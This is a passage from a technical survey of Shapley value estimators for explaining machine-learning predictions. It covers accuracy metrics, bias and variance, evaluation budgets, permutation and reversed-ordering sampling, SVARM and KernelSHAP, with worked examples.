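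Correlation between the errors of different features also makes size and ranking measures diverge. Suppose an unbiased estimator averages $R$ independent marginal contributions for each feature, with variance $\sigma_j^2$ for feature $j$. Its expected squared error, averaged over the features, is $\frac{1}{dR}\sum_j\sigma_j^2$. Whether it puts feature $i$ above feature $j$ depends instead on the variance of the difference between their contributions,

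$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\text{Cov}_{ij}.$$

If two values each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is zero, the variance of their difference is 8. With a covariance of 3, it is 2. This halves the standard deviation of the difference, so the comparison is twice as precise even though the individual values are no more precise.

Kolpaczki and colleagues found this effect in practice. Their sampler, CMCS, measures every feature's contribution to the same random coalition, which tends to make the errors positively correlated. It had almost the same mean squared error as ordinary sampling of random orderings, but a much smaller inclusion-exclusion error. The two best methods in the comparison, KernelSHAP and a sampler that groups coalitions by size, ranked in the opposite order on the two measures.

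### Bias and variance

If an estimator explains the same observation many times, its expected squared error splits into squared bias and variance:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb E[\hat\phi_j]-\phi_j\bigr)^2+\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j).$$

Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the variance by $R$ and leaves the bias unchanged. An estimator with bias 0.3 and variance 0.16 has the same expected squared error, 0.25, as an unbiased one with variance 0.25. After averaging 16 runs, the expected squared error is 0.10 for the biased estimator and 0.016 for the unbiased one. To estimate the squared bias, a researcher can square the difference between the average estimate and the true value, then subtract the sample variance divided by $R$, because noise in the average inflates the squared difference.

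Estimates can have low variance and still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues compared ways to choose 100 background rows, including cluster centres that summarize the training data. The cluster centres gave nearly the same explanation on every run. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature data set about borrowers, 89 per cent of those explanations differed in their top three features from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6 per cent for randomly chosen rows. If the full training data define the target, using cluster centres reduces variance but introduces bias.

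### Scoring conditional methods without true Shapley values

On real data, none of these errors is available for a conditional target. Researchers can still compute MSE_v, which compares the estimated value function with the prediction itself:

$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^d-2}\sum_{S}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat v(S,x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions. It may seem odd to compare $\hat v(S)$ with $f(x)$, since even the true $v(S)$ differs from the prediction when some features are unknown. To see why it works, write

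$$f(x)-\hat v(S,x)=\bigl[f(x)-v(S,x)\bigr]+\bigl[v(S,x)-\hat v(S,x)\bigr].$$

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term. The second bracket depends only on the known features, apart from randomness in the estimator that is independent of the test observation. Given the known features, the first bracket averages to zero, because $v(S)$ is the conditional expectation of $f$. The cross term therefore vanishes on average, and

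$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the variation in the prediction that remains when only $S$ is known. It is the same for every method, so differences in MSE_v estimate differences in the accuracy of $\hat v$. But its size is unknown on real data, so the distance between any method and the optimum is also unknown.

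In the two-feature example from the previous section, with $f=x_1$ and correlation 0.9, this floor is 0.095. It is the average of two terms: zero for $v(\{1\})$, because the true conditional value equals the prediction, and 0.19 for $v(\{2\})$, the variance left around the true value $0.9x_2$. A method that treats the features as independent estimates $v(\{2\})$ as 0 and has an MSE_v of 0.5. Given only a score of 0.12, a reader could not tell whether most of it was error or floor. In a simulation, researchers can compute the floor and subtract it.

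In this example, the exact marginal value function also has an MSE_v of 0.5. MSE_v is lowest for conditional expectations by construction, so it cannot be used to rank estimators of marginal Shapley values.

A further weakness is that errors in $v(S)$ can cancel. Suppose a method overestimates all six intermediate coalitions in the heart-disease example by 3 points. The Shapley value for age is still

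$$\tfrac13(19-10)+\tfrac16(28-16)+\tfrac16(22-13)+\tfrac13(28-19)=9.5,$$

and the other two values do not change either. In general, any error that is the same for all coalitions of one size cancels, provided the empty and full coalitions are correct. This method adds 9 to MSE_v and has an MAE of 0. A method that overestimates only $v(\{1\})$ by 3 points adds just 1.5 and has an MAE of 0.67. MSE_v would rank them in the wrong order.

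MSE_v also weights coalitions differently from the Shapley formula. With eight features, coalitions of three to five features carry 72 per cent of the weight in MSE_v. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a method that is poor for small coalitions may look better in MSE_v than in MAE.

The two measures agreed fairly well in the simulations by Olsen and colleagues, and the relationship between them was close to linear. In their example, the additive model with two interactions and $\rho=0.5$, the two rankings of the methods were very similar but not identical. This supports using MSE_v to separate good methods from poor ones on real data, but not to choose between two methods with almost equal scores.

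### Repeating the runs

With only one run per method, a difference in error could come from the methods or from their random seeds. Over $R$ independent runs, the average error has a Monte Carlo standard error of $s/\sqrt R$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error across runs.

Kolpaczki and colleagues report such standard errors for the average number of evaluations, over 200 runs, that each method needed to find the top five features to a set tolerance. On a wine data set, a version of their sampler needed 29,913 evaluations (standard error 641) and an earlier method needed 34,953 (1,046). If the runs are independent, the difference is about four times its standard error. On a text-sentiment task the averages were 568,261 and 626,346, but both standard errors exceeded 150,000, so the difference of 58,085 is no evidence that either method is faster. When two methods explain the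 same observations, taking the difference for each observation before averaging is usually more precise.

Averages can mislead when errors are skewed. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* reports medians and quartiles over 100 runs because the mean minus one standard deviation would often be negative. With $m=10d$ evaluations, basic KernelSHAP had a mean relative squared error of 0.033 on the small Iris data set and a median of 0.00026. The choice of summary can also change how large an improvement looks. On the Adult census data, the paper's new way of sampling coalitions reduced the mean error of an optimized KernelSHAP by a factor of 2.5 and the median by a factor of 4.8. The median describes a typical run, so checking for occasional bad explanations requires the upper quartile or a higher percentile.

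If a study explains 250 observations with methods fitted to one training set, all 250 errors depend on that set. The standard error across those observations therefore doesn't measure how the ranking of methods would change with new training data. Measuring that requires repeated training sets, however many observations the study explains.

### How much repeated explanations disagree

Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, used five different seeds to choose the 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the comparisons. The runs covered every coalition, so the choice of background rows probably caused these differences. On two smaller data sets, German Credit and Diabetes, the figures were 4.4 and 5.9 per cent.

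Disagreement was less common with larger backgrounds. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49 per cent of the comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19 per cent with 1,600. Disagreement was also common on a data set of heart-rhythm measurements with 278 features, where the leading feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of the comparisons. The background is not the only possible cause there, because the software sampled a tiny fraction of the coalitions and kept only ten features per explanation.

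The study contrasts these figures with Euclidean distance, by which almost no pair of runs disagreed. Part of that contrast comes from the thresholds. The study counted a distance as large if it exceeded a reference value from randomly generated attributions with a total size of 0.4. For Give Me Some Credit, this threshold is about 0.12. Explanations from random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation based on all the training data, so few pairs would be expected to exceed it. The 42.9 per cent figure does not depend on a threshold, but it does not measure how much the change matters. If the two leading features are nearly tied, a tiny error can swap them. The inclusion-exclusion error would distinguish such ties from serious mistakes.

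Conditional estimates also vary between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, the leading feature differed in 5.2 and 5.8 per cent of comparisons for two neural networks when the estimates were conditional, and in 7.1 and 9.0 per cent when they were marginal. The conditional method used 1,000 draws and the marginal method used 100 background rows, so the lower percentages do not show that conditional values are inherently more stable.

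Retraining the model also changes the estimates. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately, and found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller data sets. This disagreement is not necessarily error, because the true Shapley values change with the model.

The comparisons above are of one method with itself, and different attribution methods can disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In either case, researchers can't tell which explanation is right without true values.

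### Observations at the edge of the data

Averaging errors over observations can also hide a systematic pattern. In the additive simulation with two interactions and $\rho=0.5$, Olsen found that every method had large errors for the same observations, those furthest from the centre of the training data. Methods that correctly assumed a Gaussian distribution had smaller errors there than more flexible methods, but their errors were still larger than near the centre.

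Errors are probably larger at the edge partly because there is little training data there from which to learn how the features depend on each other, and partly because predictions far from the average have larger Shapley values, which leaves room for larger absolute errors. Plotting the relative squared error against distance would help to separate these two causes. In the three observations that Olsen plots, most methods' estimates still showed which features were influential, so the problem matters more to people who use the exact values than to those who want a rough ranking.

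Olsen used Euclidean distance from the mean, which does not suit data with several clusters. It can also mislead when features are strongly correlated. At correlation 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean, but the second almost never occurs. The Mahalanobis distance is a better choice for strongly correlated features because it takes the correlations into account.

### Counting evaluations and model calls

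The budget $m$ is the number of value-function evaluations. Kolpaczki and colleagues use this unit because evaluating a coalition, which may mean running a large model or retraining one, usually takes far longer than the estimator's own arithmetic. The count is also the same on every computer.

Counting marginal contributions is a poor substitute for counting evaluations, because an estimator can use the same evaluation in more than one contribution. Each contribution is the difference between two values, so ten contributions computed separately take 20 evaluations. Along a single ordering of ten features, neighbouring contributions share a value, so ten evaluations are enough if the value of the empty coalition is already known. Software limits may not be comparable either. Hwang and colleagues gave two SHAP estimators the same numerical limit, but it applied to different units in each.

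When a method averages $K$ predictions per coalition, explaining $N_{\text{test}}$ observations takes $N_{\text{test}}\times K\times m$ model calls. If it evaluates every coalition except the empty and full ones, the number is

$$N_{\text{test}}\times K\times(2^d-2).$$

With the 250 observations and 250 draws described earlier, this comes to 15,875,000 calls at $d=8$ and about $6.6\times10^{10}$ at $d=20$. For the models Olsen and colleagues timed, calls that took 3 seconds at eight features would take about 3.4 hours at twenty, and calls that took 35 minutes would take 100 days. Sampling 2,000 coalitions at $d=20$ instead would need 125 million calls.

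Regression methods instead call the model once per training observation and then evaluate their own fitted regressions. In the main experiments of Olsen and colleagues, this took 1,000 model calls and $250\times254=63{,}500$ regression evaluations.

### Processor time, elapsed time and training

Processor time is the total time that all the cores spend working, while elapsed time is how long the user waits. A job that keeps eight cores busy for ten minutes uses 80 minutes of processor time. Olsen and colleagues report processor time because only some of their methods run in parallel. Both measures depend on the hardware and the code. In their study, for example, the method that assumes independence had an unexpectedly long preparation time only because the software implemented it as a special case of a more complicated method.

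A single total time also combines training, which happens once, with computation repeated for every explanation. In one experiment by Olsen and colleagues, drawing from a fitted Gaussian distribution took 8.88 seconds per explanation and needed almost no training. Separate projection pursuit regressions explained all 250 observations in half a second, after 99 seconds of training. The regressions therefore take less total time from the twelfth explanation onwards. With a model that is much faster to call, they would need more explanations to gain this advantage, because calls to the model took up most of the Gaussian method's time. Reporting the two times separately lets readers calculate the total for their own number of explanations.

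Training time should include the time spent on tuning. Olsen and colleagues tuned their regression methods but not most of the others, and acknowledge that this gave the regressions an unfair advantage in accuracy. With default settings, their two neural networks would have trained about six and nine times faster but been somewhat less accurate.

### When equal budgets are fair

Comparing estimators at equal $m$ is fair when they use the same value function and evaluating it takes most of the time. This is usually the case when researchers compare ways to sample coalitions. If the methods also differ in $K$, the fair comparison is at equal numbers of model calls. A budget of 100,000 calls allows 1,000 coalitions with 100 draws each or 250 coalitions with 400 draws each, and the better choice depends on whether coalition sampling or integration causes more error. *Regression-adjusted Monte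 Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) tests sensitivity to integration error by adding normally distributed noise to the coalition values and plotting each estimator's error against the size of the noise.

Budgets set as multiples of $d$ should be checked against the number of coalitions when $d$ is small. With four features, $10d$ is 40 evaluations, but there are only 16 coalitions. An estimator that never repeats a coalition is then exact, while one that samples with replacement may still have an error. Comparisons at such small $d$ mostly measure how the methods handle repeated coalitions.

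When methods do different kinds of work, equal budgets are not meaningful and time is the only common unit. A tree algorithm may never evaluate a coalition separately, a surrogate regression spends most of its time on training, and an estimator that fits a large auxiliary model may spend more time on its own calculations than on the evaluations. The methods should then run on the same hardware with the same number of cores, and the times should include training and tuning. The best method after a minute may not be the best after an hour, so plotting error against time over a range of settings is more informative than reporting a single error and time.

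## Estimators that average sampled contributions

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to average over some of the $d!$ orderings instead of all of them. Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed this for general games in *Polynomial Calculation of the Shapley Value Based on Sampling* (2009), and Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to model predictions in 2010.

### Permutation sampling

The version by Castro and colleagues works as follows:

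1. Draw an ordering of the $d$ features, with every ordering equally likely.
2. Evaluate $v$ for the empty coalition.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, evaluate $v$ after each, and record the change as that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat for $R$ orderings and average each feature's contributions.

One ordering costs $d+1$ evaluations and gives one contribution for every feature. The estimates are unbiased. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$'s contribution over random orderings, then

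$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{R}=\frac{(d+1)\,\sigma_j^2}{m}.$$

The standard error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt m$. At $d=20$, 200 evaluations are enough for nine orderings, so each feature's standard error is a third of the standard deviation of its contribution. Halving the standard error takes 36 orderings, or 756 evaluations. A program that stores the values of the empty and full coalitions needs only 19 new evaluations per ordering, so 200 evaluations are enough for ten orderings.

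In the heart-disease example, the contributions have a variance of 7.25 for age and 2 for cholesterol, so nine random orderings would give standard errors of 0.90 and 0.47. In a real application $\sigma_j$ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the sampled contributions. With nine orderings that estimate is uncertain by about a quarter, so a confidence interval based on it is rough.

Every ordering gives the correct total over all features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that if the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, even one ordering also gives the correct total for every group. Adding a feature changes only its own group's part of $v$, and the changes within a group add up to that group's worth. Sampling error then affects only how each group's total is divided among its features.

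Integration error matters when the budget counts model calls instead of evaluations. Suppose each $v(S)$ is an average over $K$ draws, and the draws add $\tau_j^2/K$ to the variance of a contribution. With $C$ model calls, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{(d+1)(K\sigma_j^2+\tau_j^2)}{C},$$

which is smallest at $K=1$. One draw per evaluation makes each $v(S)$ very noisy, but it leaves more calls for new orderings, and the noise averages out across them. This only works if every ordering gets fresh draws.

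### Sampling each feature separately

Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead drew separate orderings for each feature. Each contribution then requires two evaluations, and the estimates may not sum to the correct total. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* recommends correcting this by spreading the difference evenly across the features, which brings the estimates closer to the true values in Euclidean distance.

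Separate sampling has the advantage that it can devote more evaluations to features whose contributions vary a lot. Suppose ten features have contributions with a standard deviation of 1. With $m$ model evaluations, walking through whole orderings gives a total variance of $110/m$ over the ten features, and separate sampling gives $200/m$. If we add 100 features that have no effect on the model, each ordering takes 111 evaluations instead of 11, so the total variance rises to $1{,}110/m$. An adaptive sampler that skipped these 100 features would stay at $200/m$, not counting the evaluations needed to identify them.

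The benchmark in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* is consistent with this calculation. Adaptive methods that sampled each feature separately converged fastest with 280 features, while a paired version of KernelSHAP was fastest with 10 and 79. Adding 100 useless features to the ten-feature data slowed convergence, but the adaptive methods slowed least.

### Reversed orderings

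A cheap improvement is to follow every sampled ordering with its reverse. If a feature comes early in one, it comes late in the other, and a contribution that is unusually small in one is often unusually large in the other. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, give the standard variance formula for such pairs. For $R$ orderings in $R/2$ pairs, it is

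$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{R}(1+\rho_j),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the feature's contributions in an ordering and in its reverse. For age in the heart-disease example, $\rho_j$ is −0.86. Two independent orderings give a variance of 3.63, and an ordering with its reverse gives 0.5.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing tends to work. They split the value function into an odd and an even part,

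$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2},$$

where $\bar S$ contains the features missing from $S$. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Along an ordering and its reverse, the even part gives a feature two contributions of equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel. The odd part gives it the same contribution twice.

Pairing therefore removes all the variance that comes from the even part, but the second ordering adds no information about the odd part. If the two parts contribute variances $\sigma_{\text{even}}^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{odd}}^2$, the estimate has variance $(\sigma_{\text{even}}^2+\sigma_{\text{odd}}^2)/R$ with $R$ independent orderings and $2\sigma_{\text{odd}}^2/R$ with $R/2$ pairs. Pairing increases the variance when $\sigma_{\text{odd}}^2$ is larger than $\sigma_{\text{even}}^2$. In a game with three features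 that is worth 1 when an odd number of them are known and −1 otherwise, for example, the contributions along any ordering are 2, −2 and 2. The reverse ordering assigns the same numbers to the same features, so half the evaluations are wasted. Value functions like this seem to be rare in practice. Mitchell and colleagues compared the older sampling methods on boosted-tree models for six tabular data sets, and reversed orderings were the most accurate in every experiment.

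Standard errors for paired samples have to come from the spread of the pair averages, because the two orderings in a pair are not independent.

### When one pair is exact

If the value function has no interactions above order two, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The manual of the SHAP software stated this in 2018 without a proof, which Mayer and Wüthrich supplied in 2025. The argument is short. Such a value function has the form

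$$v(S)=v(\text{none})+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,k\}\subseteq S}b_{ik}.$$

When feature $j$ joins, it adds $a_j$ plus $b_{jk}$ for every feature $k$ already present. In the reverse ordering, it adds $a_j$ plus $b_{jk}$ for every feature $k$ that was not yet present in the original ordering. For any ordering, the average of these two contributions is $a_j+\tfrac12\sum_{k\ne j}b_{jk}$, which is the Shapley value.

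The heart-disease example has a three-way interaction of −3, which disappears if we raise the prediction with all features known from 28 to 31. One pair of orderings then gives the following contributions.

| Ordering | Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 10.5 | 7.5 | 3 |

These are the exact Shapley values of the modified game, and the other two pairs of orderings give the same averages. With the original 28, this pair gave 9, 7.5 and 1.5 earlier, so the error in those estimates comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

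At $d=20$, one pair takes 42 evaluations, while full enumeration takes more than a million. If the target is marginal, any sum of functions of at most two features qualifies. This includes boosted trees of depth two, as long as the explained output is the sum of the trees and not a probability computed from it.

The result rarely helps with conditional Shapley values, because dependence between features adds interactions to the value function that the model does not have. For $f=x_1+x_2+x_3$ with standard normal features and a common correlation of 0.5, the conditional value function has a three-way interaction of $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$, although the model is linear.

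Mayer and Wüthrich also show that estimates can be exact for some features but not others. In one of their examples, the first two of five features interact only with each other, while the other three enter through an exponential function. One pair of orderings gave the exact values for the first two features, −0.8153 and −0.1830, but gave 1.48 for the fourth, whose true value was 0.60.

In a simulation with a marginal target, a model with only pairwise interactions is as uninformative for comparing paired estimators as an additive model is for comparing unpaired ones. Running two or three different pairs on a new model takes little computation and can reveal interactions of order three or higher. The value function has such interactions if the pairs disagree by more than the integration error, but it may also have them if the pairs agree.

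### Stratifying by coalition size

A feature's contribution often depends on how many features are already known. Stratified sampling estimates the average contribution separately for each coalition size and then averages over the sizes. This removes the variance between sizes and leaves the variance within them. With $n_k$ samples at size $k$ and a variance of $\sigma_{jk}^2$ within that size,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{\sigma_{jk}^2}{n_k}.$$

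In the heart-disease example, age contributes 6 when it comes first, 12 or 9 when it comes second and 12 when it comes last. Of the total variance of 7.25, 6.5 is between positions and 0.75 is within them. Sampling in proportion to $\sigma_{jk}$ would do better still, because it would draw no extra samples for the first and last positions.

Stratified sampling is difficult with many features because it has $d^2$ strata, one for each pairing of a feature with a position. Each contribution takes two evaluations, so sampling every stratum once takes about $2d^2$ evaluations. At $d=20$ that is 800, four times the budget in the earlier example. Mitchell and colleagues had to leave stratified sampling out of their experiments on the two largest data sets, which have 90 and 107 features.

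Owen sampling spreads samples across coalition sizes with less computation. It includes each of the other features in a coalition with probability $q$. Moving $q$ over a regular grid from 0 to 1 covers small and large coalitions evenly, but a coarse grid introduces some bias.

### Quasi-random orderings

Independent random orderings sometimes resemble each other, and similar orderings give similar contributions. Quasi-random methods spread the orderings more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues tested several of these methods.

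Kernel herding picks each new ordering to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible, measuring the similarity of two orderings by how many pairs of features they put in the same order. In theory the error falls as $1/R$ instead of $1/\sqrt R$. Sequential Bayesian quadrature is a related method that gives the orderings unequal weights.

Orthogonal sampling represents orderings as points on a sphere in $d-1$ dimensions, with each ordering opposite its reverse. It draws $d-1$ perpendicular directions, adds their opposites and converts each direction to the nearest ordering. This extends reversed pairs to sets of $2(d-1)$ orderings. Sobol sampling places points on the same sphere using a standard low-discrepancy sequence.

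Herding and Bayesian quadrature performed well on the data sets with 8 and 10 features but were less accurate than reversed orderings on those with 90 and 107. Sobol sampling was less accurate than reversed orderings on four of the six data sets. Orthogonal sampling was about as accurate as reversed orderings for small samples and more accurate for larger ones on all six.

Herding's advantage over reversed orderings probably shrinks as $d$ grows because the number of orderings increases so quickly. Mitchell and colleagues also computed a discrepancy score, which bounds the error for any value function of a given complexity. With 1,000 orderings of 10 features, the score was 0.013 for herding and 0.027 for reversed orderings. With 200 features, the scores were 0.026 and 0.027, and selecting the orderings by herding took four minutes.

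A full orthogonal set at $d=20$ has 38 orderings and requires 798 evaluations. A budget of 200 evaluations covers only about a quarter of the set, so reversed orderings are the sensible default with that budget.

### Using every evaluation for every feature

In permutation sampling, each evaluation helps at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Yet any coalition either contains a feature or lacks it, so its value could say something about all $d$ of them. Maximum sample reuse, which Wang and Jia introduced for a relative of the Shapley value, exploits this. As *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* sets out, it draws coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with probabilities $q(S)$ and computes

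$$\hat\phi_j=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{w_j(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\,v(S_t),$$

where $w_j(S)$ is the Shapley weight of $S\setminus\{j\}$, with a plus sign if $S$ contains $j$ and a minus sign if it does not. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is usually high because it depends on $v(S)^2$. The variance of a sampled contribution depends on the difference between $v(S\cup\{j\})$ and $v(S)$, which is usually much smaller.

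Adding a constant to every $v(S)$ changes neither the Shapley values nor the contributions in permutation sampling. In plain reuse, however, the constant cancels only on average. If a sample includes too many coalitions with age and too few without it, the estimate for age rises by an amount proportional to the constant.

In the heart-disease example, plain reuse has a variance of $1{,}430/m$ for age when the eight coalitions are drawn with equal probability, compared with $29/m$ for permutation sampling. Subtracting the average prediction of 10 from every value first reduces the variance of plain reuse to $332/m$, and subtracting 19 reduces it to $104/m$. This adjustment adds almost no computation, so anyone who tests plain reuse should report whether they centred the values. Estimators that fit a model to the value function go further and subtract a different prediction for each coalition.

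SVARM, from *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, deals with the constant differently. It is the estimator described earlier that subtracts a "without" average from a "with" average for each feature, so any constant cancels exactly. To make plain averages unbiased, SVARM alternates between two sampling distributions,

$$P^+(S)=\frac{1}{|S|\binom{d}{|S|}H_d},\qquad P^-(S)=\frac{1}{(d-|S|)\binom{d}{|S|}H_d},$$

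with $H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d$. A coalition from $P^+$ updates the "with" average of every feature it contains, and one from $P^-$ updates the "without" average of every feature it lacks.

With 200 evaluations at $d=20$, each average is based on about 23 values, including one from a warm-up phase, whereas permutation sampling would give nine contributions per feature. But the values vary more than the contributions do. For age in the heart-disease example, the values with and without the feature have variances of 27 and 7.25, a total of 34.25, while the contribution has a variance of only 7.25. Neighbouring coalitions tend to have high or low values together, so taking their difference removes shared variation that remains when they are sampled separately.

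Stratified SVARM removes much of this variance by also splitting the averages by coalition size. In the example, the two variances fall from 27 and 7.25 to 3 and 0.75. Every sampled coalition updates one average for every feature, so the method avoids the $2d^2$ evaluations that stratified contributions need. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that the gain comes from how groups of coalitions are weighted. Plain reuse weights each group by how often it appeared in the sample, while Stratified SVARM uses the known probabilities, which eliminates the variance due to random group sizes.

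In theory, reuse should be more accurate than permutation sampling when there are many features. The variance bound for SVARM is of order $\log d/(m-d)$, compared with $d/m$ for permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues measured the mean squared error of plain reuse, SVARM and permutation sampling on eight games, six of which appear here, using about $100d$ evaluations.

| Game | $d$ | Plain reuse | SVARM | Permutation sampling |
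|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 0.00075 | 0.00037 | 0.00062 |
| Estate | 15 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.0053 |
| ViT16 (images) | 16 | 0.00012 | 0.000057 | 0.00012 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.022 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.0035 |
| Crime | 101 | 36 | 15 | 2.7 |

SVARM was the most accurate of the three on the text and image games. Permutation sampling was the most accurate on the other six games, and on the two with 60 features its error was 7 and 17 times lower than SVARM's.

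The bounds and the measurements are compatible, because the bounds treat the variances as fixed while $d$ grows. In many models, contributions get smaller as the number of features grows. If a typical contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, then $\sigma_j^2$ shrinks as $1/d^2$ and the variance of permutation sampling falls roughly as $1/(dm)$. Coalition values still range from the average prediction to the full prediction, so smaller contributions don't make SVARM more accurate. SVARM's advantage on the text and image games may mean that single words and image patches change the prediction by amounts comparable to its whole range.

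## KernelSHAP and other regression estimators

Other estimators fit a regression to the sampled coalitions and use its coefficients as the Shapley value estimates. Charnes and colleagues described the connection between regression and Shapley values in 1988. Lundberg and Lee used it in 2017 to develop KernelSHAP, which became one of the most widely used estimators.

### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

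Suppose we approximate the value function by an additive one, which starts at $v(\text{none})$ and adds a fixed amount $\phi_j$ for each known feature $j$. The Shapley values are the amounts that minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\text{none})-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to the constraint that they sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$. Many papers multiply every weight by $d-1$, which does not change the solution.

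In the heart-disease example, all six coalitions have the same weight. The Shapley values 9.5, 6.5 and 2 give the following fit.

| Known features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 16 | 13 | 10 | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Additive fit | 19.5 | 16.5 | 12 | 26 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| Residual | −3.5 | −3.5 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The squared residuals sum to 42, the smallest possible total for three coefficients that sum to 18. The fit is poor because the features interact, but the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The residuals matter only when we sample coalitions, because they then determine how much the estimates vary.

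### The KernelSHAP procedure

The full regression needs all $2^d$ coalitions. KernelSHAP solves a smaller one:

1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw a coalition size $s$ between 1 and $d-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, then draw a coalition of that size at random. This selects each coalition with probability proportional to $w(S)$.
3. Evaluate $v$ for the coalition, and repeat until the budget runs out.
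4. Solve the constrained least-squares problem on the sampled coalitions, giving each draw equal weight.

The sampling already accounts for the weights, so step 4 doesn't apply them again. To write the solution, let $z_S$ be the vector with a 1 for each feature in $S$ and a 0 for the others, and let $\Delta=v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$. If $\hat A$ is the average of $z_Sz_S^\top$ over the draws and $\hat b$ is the average of $z_S(v(S)-v(\text{none}))$, then

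$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

The constraint ensures that the estimates always have the correct sum. The SHAP software can add a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. This changes the estimator, so a study of KernelSHAP should switch the penalty off or report it.

### Why the unbiased version does worse

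The bias is hard to work out because the formula multiplies $\hat b$ by the inverse of $\hat A$, and both depend on the same random coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that KernelSHAP cannot strictly be unbiased, because some samples don't have a unique solution. For example, if every draw is the same coalition, the regression cannot separate the features.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, constructed an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. The expected value of $\hat A$ depends only on the sampling probabilities, so they calculated it exactly and used it in place of $\hat A$. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census data set. Almost all the squared error of both versions was variance, which was much lower for the original. The result was the same for further predictions and two other data sets, so Covert and Lee recommend the original.

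This is because KernelSHAP's sampling error depends on the residuals of the additive fit, while the unbiased version's error depends on the whole of $v(S)$. If the value function is additive, for example, KernelSHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly once the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution. The unbiased version still has an error, because it averages the values of random coalitions without first removing the additive part. Liu and colleagues express this difference by treating both estimators as averages of $v(S)$ minus an approximation to it, which is the additive fit for KernelSHAP and zero for the unbiased version.

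The heart-disease example shows how much this can matter. The table gives the variance summed over the three features and multiplied by $m$, which does not count the empty and full coalitions. The KernelSHAP figures are large-sample approximations.

| Estimator | Subtracted from $v(S)$ | Total variance × $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | nothing | 1,739 |
| Unbiased | 10, the average prediction | 359 |
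| Unbiased | 16.5, the mean sampled value | 105 |
| Unbiased | 10, plus 6 per known feature | 71 |
| KernelSHAP | the additive fit | 42 |
| Unbiased, paired | nothing | 204 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | the additive fit | 3 |

Simple subtractions remove most of the disadvantage without introducing bias, as they do with plain sample reuse. The 6 in the fourth row is $\Delta/d$, each feature's equal share of the total.

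*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) automates the subtraction in the third row with an estimator of the same name, which keeps a running mean of the sampled values and subtracts it at the end. Li and colleagues prove that its mean squared error matches the error from subtracting the best possible constant, apart from a term that shrinks as $1/m^2$. They tested it on boosted trees for twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features. It did well for several relatives of the Shapley value, but for the Shapley value itself an unbiased KernelSHAP could be much more accurate. They suggest that subtracting a separate amount for each known feature may remove more variation than subtracting a constant, and it does so in the table.

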